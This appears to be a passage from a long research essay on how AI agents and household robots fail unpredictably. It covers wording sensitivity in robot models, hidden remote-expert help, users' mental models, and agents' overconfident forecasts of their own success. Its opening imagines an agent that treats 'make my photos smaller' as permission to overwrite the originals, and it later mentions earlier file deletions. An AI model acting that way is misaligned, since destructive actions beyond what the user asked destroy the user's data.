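Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction extrapolates a long way from tasks with clear right answers. They also worry that systematic error would dominate if developers trained a model towards a badly specified objective. A single instruction can cause similar errors. An agent that takes "make my photos smaller" as permission to overwrite the originals may overwrite them on every run.

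Results from newer models suggest that many failures do repeat. The business-task figures put a limit on how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed on a second attempt after failing the first. The chance of failing and then succeeding is the single-run rate minus pass^2, and pass^2 can't be lower than pass^20. So the chance of success after a failure is at most

$$\frac{58.3 - 46.9}{100 - 58.3} \approx 27\%$$

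If GPT-6 Astra had failed a task, it would therefore fail it again at least 73% of the time. It might fail in a different way, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show, so the user could still find the model's behaviour erratic.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, also reports recurring failures. In one of its three groups of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. Agents differed in which tasks they handled steadily. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable in the "C-stop" group and steadier in "A-go", while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse, so experience with one would be a poor guide to the other.

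## Household robots and the wording of commands

Rewording a request can make a software agent less accurate, and the effect can be far larger with robots. In a simulated kitchen, one robot model switched on a stove every time the command was "switch on the stove" but almost never when it was "switch on the hot plate". Other robot models do the same thing whatever the instruction is. Both behaviours come from the way these models learn.

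### Learning from demonstrations

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model from a vision-language model, which has already learned from a vast number of pictures and texts. They then collect *demonstrations*, which are recordings of people steering a robot through a task, and label each one with an instruction such as "put carrot on plate". Training adjusts the model until, given the camera images and the instruction, its output is close to the movement the person made.

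The network gets the same credit for a correct movement whether it used the words or only the picture. *APT* (2026) shows how little the words may contribute. Let $v$ be the images, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that anyone who sees the scene can nearly always guess the instruction, so that the remaining uncertainty about it is at most a small number $\varepsilon$. Then

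$$0 \;\le\; H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The difference between the first two entropies is how much the instruction helps predict the movement once the network has the picture. If 99% of a scene's recordings have one instruction and the rest all have another, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.08 bits. A network that ignores the words can then score almost as well in training as one that uses them. The network that ignores them is also simpler, and training is biased towards it for that reason, according to *APT*.

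An experiment in *LangForce* (2026) supports this. A model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of its attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model of the same design trained with instructions.

Even a network that does use the words may learn only a few of them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) points out that the text in robot data is often less varied than the images and movements, which may weaken the original model's language abilities. The original model's training text probably included both "stove" and "hot plate" in thousands of recipes and product reviews. But the part of the network that produces movements learns from the robot recordings, which may contain only "stove".

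Some robot models retain more of their original vision-language model's ability to link words to objects than others do. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three models from Physical Intelligence, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, all built from the same vision-language model. They moved a wine bottle in the picture and measured which part of the image the network linked to the words "wine bottle". In the original vision-language model, the link moved with the bottle. After robot training, it still did in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST.

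### The stove and the hot plate

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested π0 and π0.5 in simulation. They looked for pairs of phrases that differ by one edit and mean the same thing but give clearly different success rates. They ran each phrase 72 times on π0 in most cases and 50 times on π0.5, with the objects in different positions.

π0.5 succeeded in 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate", 6% when told to "turn on the stove", and 100% when told to "fire up the stove". π0 succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", but only 8% without the word "purple". In another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 points. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points. This copy of π0 had already received extra training on rephrased instructions, meant to prevent such differences.

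These are the worst cases a search could find, so they don't show how often an ordinary change of wording matters. Watts and Cui also did not correct their statistics for the number of pairs they tried. The missing correction can't explain a drop from 100% to 2%, but it affects the broader pattern. For π0.5, 44% of the candidate pairs showed a significant gap of at least 18 points on tasks from its final round of training, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is about what chance would produce.

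Another part of the study is more relevant to ordinary speech. People aged 11 to 85 watched videos of 12 tasks and wrote down how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do each one. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of runs with their phrases and 36.1% with the benchmark's own instructions, though the second figure is based on only one instruction per task.

The researchers then searched for the best wording of each task. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model wrote 16 versions of the instruction and the simulator scored them. Each later round started from the previous round's scores. With the benchmark's own instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that involved objects missing from its training vocabulary. With the best wording for every task, the gap shrank to 3 points. Much of π0's apparent difficulty with new objects therefore came from the words used to name them.

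Their remedy changes the robot's instructions without changing its network. They collected 5,453 scored phrases from 228 tasks, although for most tasks the score was a rough proxy based on the gripper's predicted movement. A large language model used these phrases to write lists of 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish", or replacing "onto" with "on". When a new instruction arrives, another model rewrites it once according to the rules before the robot moves.

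Rewriting reworded instructions with the learned rules improved π0's success by 16 to 27% in relative terms on tasks that weren't used to learn the rules. With Claude, the best-known of the rewriting models, success on the phrases that people wrote rose from 23% to about 28%, so the robot still failed most of the time. Claude produced a little under half of that gain without the learned rules. For π0.5, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on familiar tasks and stayed the same on others. Watts and Cui didn't test a real robot, and they leave open why the models are so sensitive to wording.

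### Robots that don't need the instruction

A year earlier, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *LIBERO-Plus*. They tested ten models on variations of LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Moving the camera or changing the robot's starting position often ruined performance. Rewriting the instruction lowered performance by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than almost any other change.

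To find out why, they gave one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction at all. Its success hardly changed on tasks that involve picking out a particular object. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of the original alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task anyway. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise found that models' outputs stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or nonsensical.

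In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewording commands lowered π0's score by 33 points and that of an older model, OpenVLA, by almost 50. A robot that ignored its instructions completely would have lost nothing, so these results don't uniformly support the researchers' conclusion that models tend to do so.

### How both findings can hold

How much the wording of a command affects a household robot depends partly on whether the robot can infer the task from the scene alone. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes how the LIBERO benchmark groups its tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the objects change from task to task, so a network can learn which task goes with which picture. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same and only the goal changes, so the network can't tell from the starting picture whether to turn on the stove or move the bowl.

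*When Vision Overrides Language* tested this idea by removing the object that belonged to the familiar task. Models then followed other instructions more often, as expected if seeing the object had triggered the old task. A result from Fei and colleagues fits the idea less well. LIBERO-Goal should also be very hard without instructions, but they report a significant loss for OpenVLA-OFT only on long, multi-stage tasks.

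The failure also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on the same five simulated tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA moved the gripper to the location they had learned from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved it to where the requested object had been during training, even though the object was no longer there.

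So the words did steer the π models, but mostly as a cue for a remembered place. This largely resolves the conflict, since the missing-instruction test used OpenVLA-OFT, while Watts and Cui studied π0 and π0.5. It also suggests why a synonym might fail. If "stove" triggers a learned movement, "hot plate" may trigger no movement, or one learned for plates. Nobody has tested this explanation for the stove.

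In π0.5, an object's remembered place and its real one compete only when the object has been moved. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object and blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction affects the movement. With both routes open, the gripper closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from the words to the movement raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made no difference, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

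These results imply that rewording alone is a poor test of whether a robot understands a request:

| Change | Robot that follows the scene | Robot that follows learned wording | Robot that understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task in new words | Succeeds | May fail | Succeeds |
| New request in a familiar scene | Does the old task | Goes to the place it learned for those words | Does the new task |
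| Object moved, same request | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place | Finds the object |

A robot that chooses its actions from the scene and ignores the command passes the rewording test as easily as one that understands the command. Real models, such as π0.5, can also mix these patterns.

### Where a paraphrase goes wrong

If models infer the task partly from the scene, paraphrases should reduce success most where only the words distinguish one task from another. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports such a test, based on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. Rewording the instructions cut VLA-Adapter's success rate from 98.2% to 46.8% and SmolVLA's from 72% to 4.5%. Yet SmolVLA was among the models that relied on the scene when Zhang and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Object. The two teams may have trained SmolVLA differently,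 but the contrast suggests that the same design can ignore the instruction when the scene is enough to identify the task and depend on its exact wording otherwise.

The same work traces the failure inside VLA-Adapter. For each reworded instruction, the researchers compared the robot's planned movement with its usual movements for all ten tasks. The closest match was the right task 67.5% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the network had often identified the task even when the robot went on to fail. They then replaced the numbers that the language part passes to the last stage of the movement part with those from the familiar wording, and success rose from 60% to 96%. The movement part was failing because the rewording slightly changed how the language part represented the same meaning.

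The failure would be especially misleading if the planner repeated the request back correctly, as Hi Robot's planner could in a spoken reply, because the owner would have no hint that the arm was about to do something else.

Newer models still fail more often when instructions are paraphrased. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, compared six publicly released systems in simulation. On standard LIBERO tasks, all six had success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%, so a buyer comparing those scores would see little difference between them. On paraphrased instructions, their success rates ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%. Three of the six results are provisional, but the other three still ranged from 51.2% to 74.3%.

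Even a published score for robustness to wording would mean little without the name of the test. Wang and colleagues also ran the language test from *LIBERO-Plus*, and success was about 13 points higher on average than on their other test. The ranking of models changed too. One model, Cosmos Policy, came second of six on the *LIBERO-Plus* test and fifth on the other.

### Why an owner can't see it coming

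The robot model π0.5 could do well when a command used one of the terms "stove" and "hot plate", but poorly when it used the other. A robot's owner has good grounds to expect otherwise, because a person who switches on the stove when asked knows what a stove is and will usually understand "hot plate" too. The owner's experience with other people supports the same assumption.

A robot that acts on what it sees, rather than on the words of a command, is even harder to detect. Suppose it clears the table every evening whatever its owner says, even if the words are nonsense. "Clear the table", "tidy up the dishes" and "take this stuff away" would all work, and the owner might conclude that the robot understands plain speech. The owner would discover the mistake only when asking for something unusual, such as leaving the glasses where they are.

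Someone with enough data can predict some of these failures. Watts and Cui extracted rules that state which words the robot handles badly, and the rules carried over to new tasks. But the rules came from thousands of scored phrases. An owner could perhaps learn to avoid "dish", but not that "purple" helps with one eggplant task and hurts with another.

Automatic rewriting spares the owner from learning the rules for wording commands, but it adds a step the owner doesn't see. If the system changes "burner" to "stove" before the command reaches the robot, the owner never learns that "burner" was a problem, and may be surprised when the next robot, without the rewriting, fails on it.

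### Real arms and real homes

All the earlier results in this section come from simulation. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and π0.5 on a real robot arm, running each of eight tasks ten times. They work at universities and Microsoft, not for the models' maker, but they were comparing the models with their own system. π0.5 put a block into a basket in all ten runs, put a baseball into a bucket in two, and never closed a drawer.

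Chen and colleagues also observed that within a task, the results of both models, π0 and π0.5, depended on how the instruction was phrased. But they changed the wording and the position of the objects together from run to run, so their success rates don't isolate the effect of wording. They also note that neither model can take in a spoken correction, so changing its behaviour requires new demonstrations and more training.

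The Californian manufacturer Figure ran the largest recent trial in homes. In September 2026, it reported that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of their attempts at household chores in 30 homes they had never been in. Levi, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, gives the count as 237 of 420. These are the company's own results, and according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, they have not been independently peer reviewed.

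Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes a test in which Figure's robot had to tidy away 13 to 15 toys, fold towels so that the four corners met to within an inch, or make a bed. Figure set the criteria beforehand, gave no credit for partial success and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for these chores. An otherwise identical model that was not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded about 9% of the time.

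The robot made beds successfully in 67% of attempts, folded towels in 62% and tidied toys in 40%, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews (2026). In many of the failed toy attempts, the robot could have left only one or two toys on the floor. If it had the same independent chance of tidying each of 14 toys, a 40% chance of tidying all of them implies about 94% per toy ($0.94^{14} \approx 0.42$).

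Figure's trial tested unfamiliar homes and objects, and Infobae's detailed account mentions no variation in the commands. Each chore had its own fixed version of the model, so the robot may not have needed any words to know which chore to do. The earlier Helix 02 started from a vision-language model, but Helix 2.5, the network in these trials, did not. The 56% is therefore evidence about a robot's chances with an unfamiliar bed, but not about how it would respond if someone asked it to "sort out the duvet".

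The owner also might not have a readable command to check. Figure's *Helix* explains that in the original Helix, the part that handles language passes only an internal numerical summary to the part that moves the robot.

### The person behind the robot

The robot company 1X takes pre-orders for a home robot called NEO, which costs $20,000 with early access or $499 a month by subscription. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X plans to begin deliveries in the United States in 2026. The company says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or more complicated tasks.

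Requiring owners to book an expert for a chore such as ironing should prevent some failures, and it tells them that 1X doesn't expect NEO to do that chore by itself. But they then see the combined performance of a robot and a person, so they can't tell from a neatly ironed shirt whether the expert intervened once or guided the whole job.

Suppose a robot working alone completes 90% of familiar chores and 30% of unfamiliar ones, but completes 95% of the unfamiliar ones with an expert's help. An owner who books an expert for every unfamiliar chore sees a success rate of at least 90% on both kinds. This could mislead them about what the robot can do alone, because they have no evidence of the 30% rate, which they would need to know the first time no expert is available. Other members of the household may not know that an expert was involved.

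Because the help has to be scheduled, owners also have to judge in advance whether a task is unfamiliar *to the robot*, and the results on wording suggest that people judge this badly. Switching on a hot plate doesn't feel like a new task to someone who has watched the robot switch on the stove. Buyers could decide much better if they had a record of what the expert did and what the robot did alone.

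### People nearby, and spills

The effect of a household robot's action can depend on who is in the room, unlike that of a file agent moving forty documents. A robot arm that swings a full kettle from the counter to the table may be doing exactly what it did in its demonstrations. This is harmless in an empty kitchen, but if a child has just run in, the same movement can scald someone. Because the instruction and the robot's skill are the same in both cases, an owner can't judge from the success rate for "bring the kettle" how dangerous the request is at a given moment.

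Simulated tests mostly check whether the object ended up in the right place, so a run can count as a success even if the arm would have hit a bystander on the way. Wang and colleagues warn that people could misread such scores as safety certificates. Their own results don't cover how severe a collision would be, how close people are, or how well a robot recovers from failures in the real world. Figure's rule about safety interventions is better because a run that a person had to stop counted as a failure, but it doesn't distinguish failures by severity, such as a dropped pillow from a near miss with someone's face.

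Misunderstood wording can also lead to dangerous actions. A robot that does nothing because it doesn't recognise "hot plate" is only a nuisance. But a robot that relies on what it sees rather than on the command, and has learned to switch on the stove in a particular kitchen, might switch it on when asked to wipe the hot plate. A benchmark counts both as failed instructions.

Many of the deletions described earlier could be reversed because a copy of the files existed somewhere, but a carpet stained with red wine can't be restored from a copy. An owner can also check a list of file moves before approving it, whereas most people couldn't understand a robot's plan given as a few hundred joint positions. The remaining options are to watch the robot and call out, which helps only if it can respond to speech and there is time, or to rely on a robot that asks before it acts.

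Irreversibility also prevents owners from learning how a robot behaves through repeated trials. Watts and Cui could run a phrase 72 times because the simulator reset everything after each attempt. An owner who wonders whether the robot understands "hot plate" has to test the phrase with a real hot plate.

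## What users expect after seeing an agent work

Owners can't safely try a robot on everything, so they have to guess what it will do from what they have already seen it do. Someone whose agent has just sorted one folder has to do the same before giving it another. Both rely on a *mental model*, which is a user's own idea of how a system works. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes mental models in general as simplified pictures of the world that people use to interpret new information and predict what comes next. A mental model can be useful even when it is wrong about how the system works. For example, someone who mistakenly thinks of an agent as a hurried assistant may still be right about when to double-check its work.

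### From one task to another

Much of a mental model comes from generalizing. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the step from one task to another the *human generalization function*. They write it as

$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

where $f$ is the system, $x'$ is a question the person has seen it answer, and $x$ is a question the person hasn't seen it answer. The value $b$ is the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the system will get $x$ right. If someone gives a model a 70% chance on a question about metabolism, sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers the estimate to 40%, then $b$ is 0.4. Often nothing changes. A correct answer about a television sitcom tells most people nothing about the model's arithmetic.

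Some of these inferences are very safe when they are about another person. An accountant who can prepare a company's tax return can also add up a column of figures. Seeing someone do the hard task is good evidence that they can do the easy one, because people usually learn difficult skills after the simpler ones they depend on and keep practising the simpler ones along the way.

A language model learns from a huge mass of text in which tax returns and sums are mixed together, rather than in school order, so skill at one need not depend on skill at the other. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2 (70B), a 2023 model. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It correctly answered which position Claire was playing after a series of swaps in a football match, but failed when an almost identical question asked about Alice. It also correctly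 answered what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to pick out the clearly immoral act when one person stabbed someone and another took away a child's games. In each case, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions people considered easy were generally easier for the models too, so a user's sense of difficulty helps predict where a model will fail. But the larger models, with more training to follow instructions, had no safe range of easy questions, meaning one where either the model makes no mistakes or people checking its answers catch them. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert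 adds that people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers at various levels of difficulty. Users who give a model only easy work therefore reduce the risk of errors but still need to check its answers.

Those models are now old. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models they couldn't include in the study, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those are old too, and hand-picked examples don't show how common a problem is. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still describes errors that people typically avoid, and attributes some of them to the models' limited working memory, but much of the work it cites dates from 2024 and 2025. Newer models surely make fewer mistakes on easy questions, but neither source establishes whether there is now a range of easy tasks that users don't need to check.

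People may keep applying human standards to agents partly because the answers sound human. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models even where those ideas don't apply. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to the model's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers may make the same mistake when a model's answers resemble people's, expecting its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

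### When the better model does worse

Wrong generalizations matter because users decide which tasks to delegate. In an invented example, each success is worth 1 to the user and each unnoticed failure costs 9. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average gain from delegating a task is

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

so delegating pays only when $p$ is above 90%. Two models could then compare as follows on 100 tasks:

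| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it would do correctly | 60 | 80 |
| Tasks users trust it with | 50 | 75 |
| Successes among those | 49 (98%) | 66 (88%) |
| Unnoticed failures among those | 1 | 9 |
| Total gain | 49 − 9 = 40 | 66 − 81 = −15 |
| Gain per delegated task | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Model B can do 20 more tasks than Model A, and a user who knew exactly which tasks it can do would gain 80 from it. But because it can do more, people are more likely to trust it with tasks it can't do, and nine mistakes cancel out all 66 successes at this penalty.

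Vafa and colleagues describe a similar case with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the second model may conclude that it can do all of mathematics and give it single-variable problems too. The second model will then make more mistakes in use than the first, although it can answer everything the first can.

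They also prove that this can happen with any such pair, as long as neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. The formula for performance in use explains why:

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the model's work made up of question $x$. Because people choose $h$ separately for each model, they could give the better model only questions it gets wrong and the weaker one only questions it gets right. The proof shows only that a reversal is possible. How likely it is depends on how people generalize.

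The researchers surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such revisions, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change estimates.

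People revised their beliefs predictably enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict from the two questions whether a belief would change. Its area under the curve on new pairs was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was correct. BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which implies that people give more weight to mistakes than to successes. People seemed to infer little about a hard question from a right answer to an easy one, but they counted a wrong answer to an easy question heavily against the model they were judging.

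The researchers then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the real answers of eight language models. Their score penalises confidence in wrong answers more heavily the more cautious the user is. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best for users who required 50% or 90% confidence before delegating. For users who required 99%, it scored worst, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

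The evidence for a reversal is weak. It doesn't appear at the 90% threshold of the invented example, and even at 99% the difference is small. At that level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. Scores near 0.38 or 0.39 imply that people would be a little over 60% confident in every model's wrong answers, with GPT-4 only slightly ahead. There is stronger evidence that people are poor at telling which questions any of these models will get wrong. But even that evidence comes from predicted beliefs after a single observed answer, and nobody in the study delegated anything. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models.

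### First hours with an agent

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people in the United States try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long video call, each attempted two tasks while thinking aloud. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple enough for the agents, and participants generally completed them and liked the results.

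Even so, Shome and colleagues identified five barriers:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour didn't fit the user's mental model | Some users gave only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole task |
| Users had to trust the agent before they had reason to | One user didn't want to hand over Google account details |
| The agent didn't adapt to how the user liked to work | A user who knew little about bats got slides with almost nothing but photos of them |
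| Communication took too much effort | Important steps disappeared in long, uniform logs |
| The agent was bad at recognising its own limits | Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites it couldn't control |

Users both underestimated and overestimated how much agents would do on their own. One person expected to have to supply material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research. Others expected Operator to make slides by itself, but it repeatedly asked them to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides, and one complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

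An agent's usability rating on one task was also a poor guide to its rating on the next. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for slides, while Manus averaged 78.0 and 90.6. Someone who had tried the agents only on holiday planning would probably have picked Operator for slides, where Manus scored higher. Each average comes from 10 to 13 people, so the figures are rough, and they measure how usable people found the agent, not how often it succeeded.

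Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. The interviewer sometimes asked participants what they expected to happen next, but the researchers didn't score these expectations against what happened, so the study doesn't show how often participants were right.

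The tendency to take the blame also appears with robots. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), 42 people instructed a "trainee robot" to put twelve items of clothing into four baskets. The robot was a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses, which participants weren't told in advance. For 26 participants, the actor made deliberate mistakes on items 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12, most often by dropping the item in the wrong basket.

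Some participants apologised and wondered whether their instructions had been wrong. Others repeated the instruction more loudly or in more detail ("in the basket on your right hand side that is nearest to you"). But the script determined when the mistakes happened, whatever participants said. Anyone who concluded that clearer instructions would help was mistaken, much like the traveller who reworded the flight request.

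Participants also reacted less strongly as the errors continued. One person laughed and leaned towards the robot at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Barnard and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptance or resignation. Participants may also have learned that the robot often made mistakes, but not *which* item it would get wrong next. A few did stop a mistake in time, such as the person who called out "No, not that one" as the actor playing the robot was about to drop an item in the wrong basket. But they were reacting to a movement already under way, which is much easier than predicting the error when giving the instruction. Some participants also said that the robot's appearance made it hard to know what to expect or how much it understood. This is probably because a human played the robot, and the effect might be different with a mechanical arm.

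### Asking people to predict failures

An early direct test used a system that answered questions about pictures. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) showed people a picture and a question, such as "How many people are there?", but not the system's answer, and asked them to predict whether it would be correct.

In the first experiment, 88 people with no experience of the system correctly predicted whether it would succeed 59.9% of the time. They would have scored 61.5% by predicting success every time. When successes and failures had equal weight, they scored 54.2%, which is better than the 50% expected by chance. Their main error was optimism, as they predicted success on 75% of the questions. They often expected the system to count correctly, but it counted badly because it had no mechanism for counting. Counting the people in a photo is easy for a person,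 so they seem to have made the same mistake of assuming that what is easy for people is easy for the system.

In the second experiment, each participant saw one question with 100 different pictures. During the first 50, some participants learned after each prediction whether the system had been right. Nobody got feedback on the last 50. On those, people who had never had feedback predicted correctly 62.7% of the time, and people who had were 13 points more accurate. When people had to predict the system's exact answer, feedback raised accuracy from 21% to 51%. Those given feedback learned, for instance, that the system usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

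Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people given explanations as well as feedback predicted failures no better than those given only feedback. The explanations showed either how confident the system was in its five likeliest answers or, as a heat map, which parts of the picture influenced it. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, a 2018 study with 280 participants, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues also tried explanations without feedback and again found no significant difference. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

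The explanations may have contained too little information. A small neural network predicted success or failure with 81% accuracy when it used the system's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers, but with only 61% accuracy when it used the top five, which were all that the bar chart showed people. The experiments are therefore evidence against those particular displays, and a better one might still work.

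In January 2023, Kelly and colleagues tested people's expectations of language models by having 203 participants answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. The researchers had matched the AI systems to real people with similar accuracy on each topic. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more.

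Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, without reaching the AI's true performance. After all 16 sets, people still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans. The AI systems' strengths varied by topic about as much as people's did, but participants expected an AI to be more consistent across topics than a person. For example, they expected an AI that did well on cities to do well on art too. A user with this bias would overlook an agent's weak areas because of its strong ones.

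People also misjudge how long tasks will take with an AI's help, evidently even when they know their own abilities well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. Their predictions for working without AI were much closer (99 seconds predicted, 94 actual). *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), which reports closely related results, found that AI saved time only on difficult tasks, although people also expected savings on easy ones.

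None of these studies asked ordinary users to predict on which tasks a current agent would fail. The image-question experiments came closest, but their system only gave short answers, and users didn't have to delegate any actions to it. A modern version could ask people to estimate an agent's chance of success on each of their own tasks before it started, and have someone else check the results. Without such a study, researchers can only infer how well today's users can foresee an agent's failures.

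### Whether practice is enough

Many people would reply that users learn to predict failures, just as office workers learn which printer jams. The image-question experiments support this, because seeing 50 examples made people clearly better at predicting failures. In an informal comparison, a researcher who worked on such systems predicted failures with 80% accuracy, while a researcher from a neighbouring field managed 60%. Shome and colleagues also accept that some of the barriers may shrink as users gain experience.

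Practice can help users predict an agent's failures, but they have to find out whether each run succeeded, see enough failures to notice a pattern, and blame the right cause. The pattern must also be simple enough to learn. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which people understood an AI less well as the boundary between its successes and errors became more complex or random. The image-question experiment met these conditions unusually well, because participants worked with one question throughout and saw the correct outcome after every guess. Someone who uses an agent for email, travel and spreadsheets gives it varied tasks and doesn't see the correct outcome after each one. Practice must also resemble the real work, unlike Summer Yue's trial of OpenClaw on a small test inbox.

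Unnoticed errors do the most damage to learning because they look like successes. Suppose a user gives Model B, from the earlier example, 100 tasks of the kind people trust it with. It fails at 12, and the user notices two. Its record now appears to be 98%, exactly like Model A's true record, so the user has every reason to continue. But the ten unnoticed failures cost 90, which is more than the 88 successes are worth. More practice of this kind only makes the user more confident. (Whether experience helps people notice failures is a separate question.)

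Users may react too strongly to the errors they notice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which people became especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. A user might therefore stop using a good agent after it sends one embarrassing email and keep a worse one whose mistakes are harder to see.

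As an agent improves, its users see fewer failures and so learn more slowly where it still fails. In the image-question experiment, the system failed on about 42% of the questions, so a typical participant saw around 21 failures during the 50 training examples. If an agent fails on 2% of tasks, a user would need to give it about 1,050 tasks to see as many failures, even if they noticed every one. At ten tasks each working day, that would take roughly five months.

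In five months, an update can also make some of the user's experience out of date, and nothing in the text box shows which part. Some of that experience may still apply, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues found informally that people who had learned to predict one image-question system could also predict another. They still recommended familiarising users again after every major update, with examples of what the system now gets right and wrong. Users of a frequently updated agent would have to repeat that training several times a year, and someone would have to prepare the examples each time.

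## Whether an agent can warn its user

Users may not need to predict which tasks an agent will fail if they are warned in time. The agent might state its own chance of success, or a separate program might predict it from past results. The agent might also stop and ask when it isn't sure what the user wants.

### The agent's own forecast

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial repairs to real software. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It made its first estimate before the work began, when it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. It estimated again a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and once more after seeing the finished change to the code, known as a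 patch. In a final version, its prompt told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
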